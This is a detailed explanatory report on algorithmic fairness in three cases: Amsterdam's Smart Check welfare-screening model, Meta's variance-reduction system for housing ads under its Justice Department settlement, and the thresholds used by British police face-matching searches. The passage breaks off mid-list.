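Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications by how likely they were to need investigating. The city tested it for bias and corrected a gap between groups, but then found gaps in the opposite direction when it tried the model on live applications. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back the totals.

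### What the city built

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to the enforcement department. Investigators there can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, which may delay the first payment. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

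The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening and send fewer people to enforcement, with errors found in a larger share of their cases. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people have to repay any benefits they were overpaid. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the main aim, ahead of catching as many fraudsters as possible.

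A flag did not stop anyone's benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in its Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating. A second employee then investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's total assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postcodes. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) names the use of sensitive information such as age or gender as a frequent cause of bias.

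The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. City employees had decided which of those cases were "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that a model trained on people's past decisions can reproduce their mistakes. The cases also differed from ordinary applications because someone had already found a reason to investigate them. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the normal process.

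### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city required the false positive share, meaning the proportion of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged, to be equal across groups. It regarded needless investigation as the main harm and wanted to spread it evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric measured how efficient the predictions were, not how they affected vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because an office needs to investigate only the people it flags. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others made no mistake.

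However, the false positive share doesn't account for how many people in each group had applications that weren't worth investigating. The confusion tables that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had applications worth investigating. If a corrected model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would meet the city's constraint. But it would flag 15 of every 40 non-Dutch applicants whose applications weren't worth investigating (about 37%), and 15 of every 53 such Dutch applicants (28%). Those non-Dutch applicants would be almost a third more likely to face an investigation than their Dutch counterparts.

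These figures also depend on the investigators' findings being correct. If investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some wrongful flags would be counted as correct, and the measured share would understate the burden on that group.

The metric also leaves out missed errors. This omission is odd for a project meant to prevent debt, because an applicant whose mistake goes unnoticed may have to repay the money later.

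### The first test

The city first ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center also reports that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

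The developers also measured bias in the caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city needed this comparison to know whether Smart Check would be better or worse than the caseworkers for a given group. On nationality, the original model would have replaced a bias against Dutch applicants with one against migrants.

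### How the reweighting worked

The city responded by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and more to those whose cases had not. For Western applicants it did the reverse. The numbers below are invented, and the weights follow a common formula:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 600 | 0.917 | 550 |
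| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 400 | 1.125 | 450 |
| Western, worth investigating | 500 | 1.1 | 550 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 500 | 0.9 | 450 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 50% of the Western ones were worth investigating. Weighting makes both figures 55%, so nationality no longer helps predict the label. Features that predict the label partly because they correlate with nationality, such as the number of addresses, are therefore less useful to a model trained on the weighted data.

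The correction targeted only nationality, and it largely worked on the earlier applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, although the gap between men and women remained. In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to its Algorithm Register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim was still in the entry in September 2025, two years after the system went out of use.

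Reweighting made the model less fair in two ways that the city's chosen comparison did not show. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, so the reliability of a flag differed more between the two groups. Lighthouse Reports also found that the original model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and that reweighting widened this gap. This happened before the pilot and is separate from the reversals that followed.

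A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Reweighting by nationality can affect parents because it changes how strongly every feature is linked to the label. If many of the Western applicants whose cases gained weight had children, features common among parents would become stronger predictors of a problem with an application. The city could have measured this effect by running its existing test on parenthood too. It had reason to do so, because the Fraud Scorecard, an older Dutch scoring system that Amsterdam had used, counted parenthood as a risk factor.

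### The live pilot

Smart Check then scored nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot, and this time an investigation could have consequences for the applicant. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but according to the city it began in April.

The direction of the gaps on both nationality and sex reversed:

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
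|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| Original model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch nationals, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

Sources disagree about how well the model selected applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, it sent more people to investigators and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. But openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. According to the same evaluation, the bias analysis was inconclusive.

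The accounts also differ on whether the city had anything to compare the model with during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, a partner in the same investigation, says in its technical account that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the technical account is right, both the good and bad verdicts on the model's performance are based on comparing the pilot with a different period, when different people were applying.

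### What could explain the reversal

A badly set threshold best explains the extra investigations. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating and the model's scores were accurate for them, so that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was worth investigating. If only 7% of ordinary applicants were worth investigating, and the features otherwise worked the same way, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and the city could easily have raised it.

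The reversal is harder to explain by a low threshold. A low threshold flags too many people in general, but it affects Dutch applicants more only if an unusual number of them score just above it. That is possible, and raising the threshold might then have narrowed the gap, but it might also have widened it.

Reweighting is a likely cause of the change on nationality, since it was used to shift the scores in that direction. But it can't be the whole explanation, because on the earlier applications the reweighted model treated the nationality groups almost equally and still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Unless the reversal was chance, the new applications, or how investigators judged them, must also have differed.

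The applicants may well have changed. The first test covered people who applied in 2021 and early 2022, during the pandemic, and the pilot covered people who applied in 2023. Reweighting corrects for the links between nationality, features and errors in the old data. If those links had weakened by 2023, the same correction would be too large and would leave Dutch applicants worse off. On this account, the reversal required both the reweighting and the change in applicants.

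The investigators' judgements may also have changed. In the first test, experts rechecked old applications knowing that nothing would happen to the applicants, while in the pilot they handled live cases. If they applied a different standard, "wrongly flagged" meant something slightly different in the two tests. The pilot's pattern also ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own on both nationality and sex. Human judgement, or the mix of people who apply, might have produced some of that pattern, but this is a guess based only on those two matches.

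Chance is a more plausible explanation than the journalists' accounts suggest. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, that probability would be about 3%. The 22% difference would reach the usual level of statistical significance only if the model wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of all applicants. Two reversals seem less likely to be chance than one, but both came from the same 1,600 applications and the same flags, so they aren't independent evidence.

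The available data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The journalists received totals for one attribute at a time, such as sex or citizenship, so they could not follow individual applicants or check whether, for example, Dutch women accounted for both reversals. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding, although the overall findings were the same. Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city to run the tests honestly, and saw no sign that it hadn't.

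A better experiment would score the same new applications with both versions of the model. Investigators who did not know the scores would then check every application that either version flagged and a random sample of the rest. That would show how the reweighting affected current applicants and how many errors both versions missed.

### Disagreement over the project

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the city used algorithms on citizens' data without enough democratic control, and that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

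The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the project. This dealt with part of the first objection but not the one about proportionality, because a model can spread wrongful flags evenly and still screen far too many people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed and that there was too much emotion in the group. Others the city consulted, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the project.

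Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned that correcting for migration background would not protect women with a migration background. The city checked only one attribute at a time, so it could not have ruled this out. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project, arguing that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. The second argument is stronger. Caseworkers also treat people unequally, but after three years of development and a pilot, the city still had no agreed evidence that the model was better at finding errors.

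De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A wrongful flag from such a system would do much less harm.

### Why the city stopped

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but he conceded that they could not rule out that it was discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have struggled to defend an algorithm with an enormous bias. The council accepted the decision in April 2024.

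openresearch.amsterdam gives a more exact reason. The city had made it a condition that it could prevent unintended discrimination with certainty, and Smart Check could not meet it. No pilot of 1,600 people could have met it either. With 800 men and 800 women and wrongful flags at around 15%, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.5 percentage points in each direction, so even a measured gap of zero would not have proved that the model was fair.

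Applying a tolerance borrowed from elsewhere to the size of the gap would not have settled the matter. If the four-fifths threshold is applied to wrongful flags, the original model fails on Dutch citizenship, with a ratio of about 0.77, and the pilot passes on sex, with a ratio of 0.82. A five-point limit might have left the result on sex undecided. The city's decision to stop was still reasonable, because it had promised a model that was both fairer and more effective and could not convincingly show either. But the decision was a judgement about how much doubt to accept, and the city had not set a realistic limit beforehand.

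The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, first heard about the project the month officials planned to start the pilot. She recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents in person.

Stopping the model also meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always pointed this out, but she did not see it as an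 argument for the model.

Bodaar has said the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Amnesty International went further in June 2026, calling for a ban on risk profiling by governments and asking public bodies to stop at once, without waiting for the law (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). Such a ban would remove the risk of a biased model but would not change the bias of caseworkers.

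The city did plan to measure that bias. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the City of Amsterdam accepted that it could not fully prevent human bias and announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would include people whom no caseworker or model had singled out, so they could show how common errors really are in each group. By June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times.

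## Meta's housing advertisements

Amsterdam tested its model without saying in advance how large a gap it would accept. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed with the US Justice Department to meet fixed limits for housing ads, and an outside firm checked its results every four months. But researchers who ran their own ads found that meeting the limits tended to mean reaching fewer people for the same money.

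### The lawsuit and the settlement

In 2019 Meta settled a case with civil rights groups and stopped housing, job and credit advertisers from choosing their audience by age, gender or ZIP code. Around the same time, outside researchers found that Meta's software could steer an ad towards some groups even when the advertiser had chosen a very broad audience, according to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023).

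In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads. It alleged disparate impact and disparate treatment, the latter because it believed Meta had intentionally classified users by protected characteristics. The complaint, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, cites as grounds all seven characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act: race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin.

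The two sides filed a settlement at the same time as the lawsuit, and Meta denied any wrongdoing. The company paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it also had to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and to build what the agreement calls a Variance Reduction System.

This system compares groups on only two attributes, sex and race or ethnicity. Meta estimates race or ethnicity from surnames and addresses. For housing, job and credit ads, Meta says it also removes inputs to its delivery models that appear to identify any of several dozen characteristics, including disability, primary language, military service and breastfeeding. But removing an input doesn't show whether disabled people or families with children see housing ads as often as other people do, and the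 settlement doesn't require anyone to check. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes age as a third attribute the system could compare, but Meta launched the system without it.

### How the system measures variance

The settlement's fairness metric compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time. A group's eligible ratio is its share of this weighted audience. Its delivery ratio is its share of the housing ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on a screen.

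The formula, as given by Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, is:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

(This is unrelated to the usual statistical meaning of variance.) Here is an invented example for race:

| | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
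| Black | 15% | 28% | 13 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 14% | 1 point |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 26 points, so the variance is 13%. The formula halves the sum because the sum includes every misplaced impression twice, once for the group with too many and once for a group with too few. Matching the eligible audience exactly would require moving 13% of the impressions from Black users to the other groups.

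The settlement's two tolerances are 10% and 5%. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, a 10% limit permits a 60–40 split. Women would then see the ad two-thirds as often as men, which is below four-fifths. The 5% limit permits 55–45, a ratio of 0.82. Small groups have much less protection. If a group's eligible ratio is 8%, an ad that nobody in the group sees can have a variance of 8%, which is within the 10% limit. Kearns and colleagues' subgroup constraint has the same weakness.

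The baseline also gives more weight to heavy users. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women saw twice as many ads last month. Their eligible ratio is 67%, so an ad has zero variance if women account for two-thirds of its impressions. This is partly reasonable, because people who spend more time on Facebook have more chances to see any ad, but it makes the baseline depend on Meta's earlier delivery decisions. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, recommends fairness goals that don't depend on past delivery.

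### How it changes the bids

Meta fills each advertising slot by auction. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. These predictions are one way that delivery can become skewed even when the advertiser does nothing to skew it. If the software predicts that women are more likely than men to click on an ad for a flat, the ad will win more of the auctions to be shown to women.

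The Variance Reduction System intervenes through the bid, which Meta normally sets on the advertiser's behalf:

1. The ad runs as usual until enough people have seen it.
2. The system totals the impressions by sex and by estimated race, adds random noise to protect privacy, and compares the result with a sample of the eligible audience.
3. When the ad next competes for a slot, a model receives the latest comparison and a numerical summary of the person who would see the ad. It then raises or lowers the bid.
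4. The system keeps measuring and adjusting until the campaign ends.

Suppose an advertiser bids $5 per click, the person has a 2% chance of clicking, and the ad's quality is worth $0.02. The total value is $0.12, so the ad loses to a rival worth $0.13. If the ad has been reaching too few people in this person's group, the system might raise the bid by 20%. That brings the total to $0.14, and the ad wins. For people in a group that has seen the ad too often, the system might lower the bid by 20%. That brings the total to $0.10, and the ad loses to some rivals it would otherwise have beaten.

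Meta trained the model on past data to learn by trial and error which adjustments reduce variance. The model never receives anyone's sex or race, but it must be working through proxies, because it couldn't shift impressions from one racial group to another unless the summaries carried some information about race. Meta says the added noise helps stop the system from learning individuals' characteristics with much accuracy. It also admits that the system has fewer chances to correct an ad with few impressions, that measurements arrive late, and that reducing variance on one attribute can conflict with reducing it on another.

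### Coverage targets and the reviewer

The two sides agreed on targets for coverage, the share of housing ads within a limit over a four-month period, so Meta does not have to keep every ad within the limits. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, verified the results. The figures below are for May to August 2024 and come from the October edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

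| | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, within 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, within 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Coverage adds a second tolerance. Up to 19% of the larger ads can exceed the 10% variance limit for race by any amount, so an ad that only white users saw would count the same as one with a variance of 10.1%.

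Meta also met every target from January to April 2024, though more narrowly. Its smallest margin was 1.3 points, on the target for race within 10% among ads with 300 or more impressions.

Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its answers matched Meta's exactly. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but doesn't show that the totals were correct. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

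Guidehouse repeated the calculations and also built artificial data to test Meta's methods. It found that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off that Meta uses to assign people a race, but accepted the cut-off as standard practice. The privacy noise can also make variance look smaller for ads with few impressions, because Meta doesn't let a noisy count fall below zero.

In the June edition, Guidehouse reported that a fault in early January 2024 had made some samples of the eligible audience too small. Meta had also left some housing ads out of the calculation because their advertisers had chosen more than one category, such as housing and credit, although those ads still went through the system. Guidehouse estimated the possible effect of the problems in each period's data and concluded that Meta would have met its targets anyway.

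The settlement also specified what would happen if Meta missed its targets. If it missed them in one period, it had to explain why and how it would fix the problem. If it missed them in two periods in a row, the Justice Department could start a dispute process that might end in court.

### What the terms allow

Imana and colleagues identified three ways Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads. The terms allow all three, but the researchers don't claim to have found Meta using the first two.

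The settlement counts impressions instead of people. If men and women have equal eligible ratios, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance by sex. The repeated views may help that woman, but not the other women who might have wanted the flat. Imana and colleagues would measure reach, the number of different people who see an ad, as would Ebadolahi.

Coverage also gives every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets with small campaigns and leave the largest ones uncorrected. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. Exempting the largest 19% of these ads would exclude 78.9% of impressions, compared with about 19% if the exempt ads were chosen at random. At the 5% limit for race, which Meta can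 miss on 39% of ads, exempting the largest ones would exclude 90.3% of impressions.

These figures are for political ads, and impressions may be less concentrated among the largest housing ads, although the researchers say that data published by Meta support the comparison. The reviewer's results also offer some evidence against the worst case. In both periods, coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300, so ads with 300 to 1,000 impressions must have missed the limits more often than larger ones, as one would expect if the system had less time to correct them. These results don't show how Meta treated ads with a million impressions. Guidehouse had the impression counts for every ad, so it could have settled the question by publishing the share of impressions that came from ads within the limits.

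Finally, the terms don't prohibit levelling down. If 600 women and 400 men would normally see an ad once each, and the eligible audience has equal numbers of women and men, Meta could reach zero variance by showing it to 400 of each. Two hundred fewer women would see the ad, with no increase in the number of men who see it. The researchers' experiments suggest that something like this happens.

### The paired experiments

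Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice and switched the system on for one copy by declaring it a housing ad. Real housing ads were unsuitable because Meta requires advertisers to declare them and may reject undeclared ones. The researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They chose subjects that they expected Meta to deliver unevenly or that carried a risk of discrimination.

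Each copy had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so the researchers uploaded only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from the rest, and inferred viewers' race from where the ad appeared. With six ads, two attributes and three audiences for each, they had 36 pairs.

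The system reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct.

Outsiders can't see Meta's baseline, so the researchers estimated it from the average delivery of the ads declared as housing, which was 42% Black and 58% white. Using those ads to set the baseline makes them look close to it almost by definition. But a separate estimate, based on how many of the uploaded voters Meta had matched to accounts, gave nearly the same split (43% and 57%). The improvement is also too large and consistent for the choice of baseline to explain.

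Across the 36 pairs, the system reduced mean reach by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by an average of 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding because every copy had the same budget. A landlord's ad that would have reached 10,000 people without the system would reach about 9,000 for the same money.

The researchers examined who lost exposure in the hair product ad, which without the system went disproportionately to Black users and women. In four of the ad's six pairs, three comparing users by sex and one by race, both groups lost exposure. In a fifth pair, one group lost substantially while the other had no matching gain. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, which they say does not affect their conclusions. This is direct evidence of levelling down, but it comes from a single ad.

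The researchers also tested Meta's voluntary extension of the system. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced that Meta had launched it for US job and credit ads in October 2023. The hair product ad gave these results:

| Declared as | Share of impressions going to Black users |
|---|---|
| Not in a special category | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

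Variance stayed above 10% for the job and credit versions. The settlement's targets apply only to housing, and this small test suggests that Meta's system did much less to reduce variance where no agreement required it.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

The experiments have several limits. None of the ads was for housing, and people may respond differently to an ad for a flat than to one for a hair product. The researchers noticed that the system took a few hours to have an effect, so a landlord who advertises for a month might see a different loss of reach than a one-day campaign would show. The tests covered one state and only Black and white users. The two copies of each ad went to different people so that the copies wouldn't compete with each other, which means some of the difference in cost may reflect what other advertisers were bidding that day.

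Declaring an ad as housing may also do more than switch on the bid adjustments. Meta says it removes sensitive inputs from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads, so the software may have predicted clicks better for one copy than for the other. The missing inputs probably don't explain the fall in racial variance, because the job and credit versions should have lost them too, yet those versions stayed almost as skewed as the undeclared one. They could explain part of the change in reach and cost. The 12% increase is therefore best read as the effect of declaring a small ad as housing, and it is uncertain how much of it the variance system caused.

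### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler way to balance an audience. They divided the $20 equally between four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared their combined results with those of one $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They repeated this for the same six ads, again with 36 comparisons.

Splitting the budget reached more people in every group in the vast majority of comparisons, at a lower cost per person. The researchers conclude that the loss of reach comes from how Meta built its system and that fairer delivery needn't cause it. They present the method as an example of what is possible, not as a finished replacement.

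The test favors running a separate campaign for each group, because the researchers knew each voter's race from public records. Meta would have to estimate race, and would put some people in the wrong campaign. The four groups in the test were also the same size. In a real audience, an equal split would give a quarter of the money to a group that made up 5% of users, so Meta would have to divide the budget in proportion to group size. The researchers acknowledge that equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions. The results they report for this test cover reach and cost, but even a cheaper method would have to meet the 10% limit to satisfy the settlement.

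Budget splitting also poses a legal difficulty because it sorts people by race and sex before assigning them to campaigns, while Meta's system keeps those labels out of individual decisions. A court suspicious of race-conscious decisions might well object more to budget splitting than to Meta's system, even if splitting reached more people of every race.

The comparison still weakens any claim that Meta had to reduce reach. Meta could keep its present system and require that total impressions not fall, as Imana and colleagues also suggest. It could also bear some of the cost instead of passing it on to advertisers.

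### After June 2026

The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced what happened to the system after that date, and public information had become scarce well before then.

Austin's page included a promise to post the reviewer's reports as they came out, but in July 2026 its latest entry was from December 2023. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, the last from October 2024. The settlement called for about five more. Meta and Guidehouse may have produced them, but neither page shows whether Meta kept meeting its targets.

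Meta still bars housing advertisers from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code, according to *Special Ad Categories*, its page for developers updated in May 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only cosmetic edits to a related help page between 28 June and 1 August. But these rules date from the 2019 settlement and govern what advertisers can select, so they don't show whether Meta has switched off the Variance Reduction System.

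Meta still has legal reasons to keep the system running, though they are weaker now that the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. The 2022 lawsuit also alleged intentional discrimination, and the government's promise not to sue again over the same allegations lasted only as long as the settlement. Private plaintiffs can still sue.

Outsiders could check fairly cheaply whether the system still works, since the 36 pairs of ads had a combined budget of $1,440. If researchers reran the ads and found that declaring an ad as housing no longer reduced racial variance, the likely explanation would be that Meta had switched the system off or weakened it.

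## Face-matching thresholds in British police searches

British police have published no limit on how unevenly their searches to identify people in recorded footage can affect different groups, whereas Meta agreed to public limits on how unevenly its housing ads could reach them. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that a chief constable sets one operating threshold for all forces. That threshold also determines how much more often the software wrongly matches some groups than others.

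### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone. Forces run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Each search has five steps:

1. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, called the probe, often from CCTV or a phone.
2. Software made by the company Cognitec scores custody photographs for how similar they are to the probe.
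3. The software returns the highest-scoring photographs, leaving out any below the threshold.
4. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any convincing match to an investigator.
5. The investigator has to look for other evidence before acting, because police treat a match as intelligence and not as proof.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches with strangers who look like the person in the probe image. It also removes some correct matches that would have given police useful leads, because a blurred or badly lit picture of someone may not score highly against that person's own custody photograph.

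A false match can harm someone in the database, who may become a suspect, but it does no direct harm to the person in the probe image.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software for the Home Office and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers from six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. In 3,513 searches, the database included a photograph of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, it did not, so anyone the software returned was a false match.

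| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct match found, all volunteers** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False match returned, all volunteers** | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
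| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

The gap in false match rates between Black and white women was 1.2 percentage points at a threshold of 0.85, 9.8 points at 0.80 and 35.3 points at 0.75. A five-point tolerance would allow only the 0.85 threshold. Checking sex and ethnicity separately would have understated the disparity. At 0.80, the false match rate was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black volunteers, but 9.9% for Black women. Rates also varied by age, from 2.2% to 5.2% for the age groups under 42, compared with 0.1% for older people.

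Journalists often reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio, 9.9% to 0.1%, is very imprecise. The standard error for white women is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all their false matches came from a single volunteer. One more such volunteer would have roughly halved the ratio. The difference of nearly 10 percentage points is much more reliable.

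The highest threshold, 0.90, removed every false match in the test, but the share of correct matches the software found then differed by ethnic group. It found 97.9% for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. The laboratory thinks a missed match does little harm to the person in the probe image. A missed match may matter a great deal to the victim of an unsolved crime, or to a family when police are trying to identify a body.

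### How real searches differ from the test

The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit. CCTV stills are often blurry or poorly lit, so a high threshold would probably miss more correct matches in real use than it did in the test.

The real database is also about 100 times as large, which gives each probe many more chances to resemble a stranger. If each extra photograph independently carried the same risk of a false match, the overall false match rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to nearly 20%. The true rate is probably lower, because some faces have many more lookalikes than others. But a threshold that produced no errors among 180,000 photographs could easily produce some among 19 million.

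The real database also has a different mix of people from the test database. False matches usually come from the same group as the probe, and the test database had as many Black women as white men. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, about 69% of the people in these six groups were white men and 1% were Black women. If the real database has a similar mix, white men have many more potential lookalikes in it than Black women do. The gaps in real searches could therefore be quite different from those in the table.

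It also matters whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the probes matched those arrest figures:

| | Share of probes | Share of top-ranked false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women have the highest error rate per search, but Asian men account for three times as many false matches because police arrest far more Asian men. A force trying to reduce the number of people wrongly suspected would need both sets of figures.

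### A higher threshold, briefly

Early results from the test reached the Home Office between March and October 2024, according to another minister, Lord Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*. The journalists Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to establish what the police did about them:

1. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.
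2. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Its documents say this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and gender.
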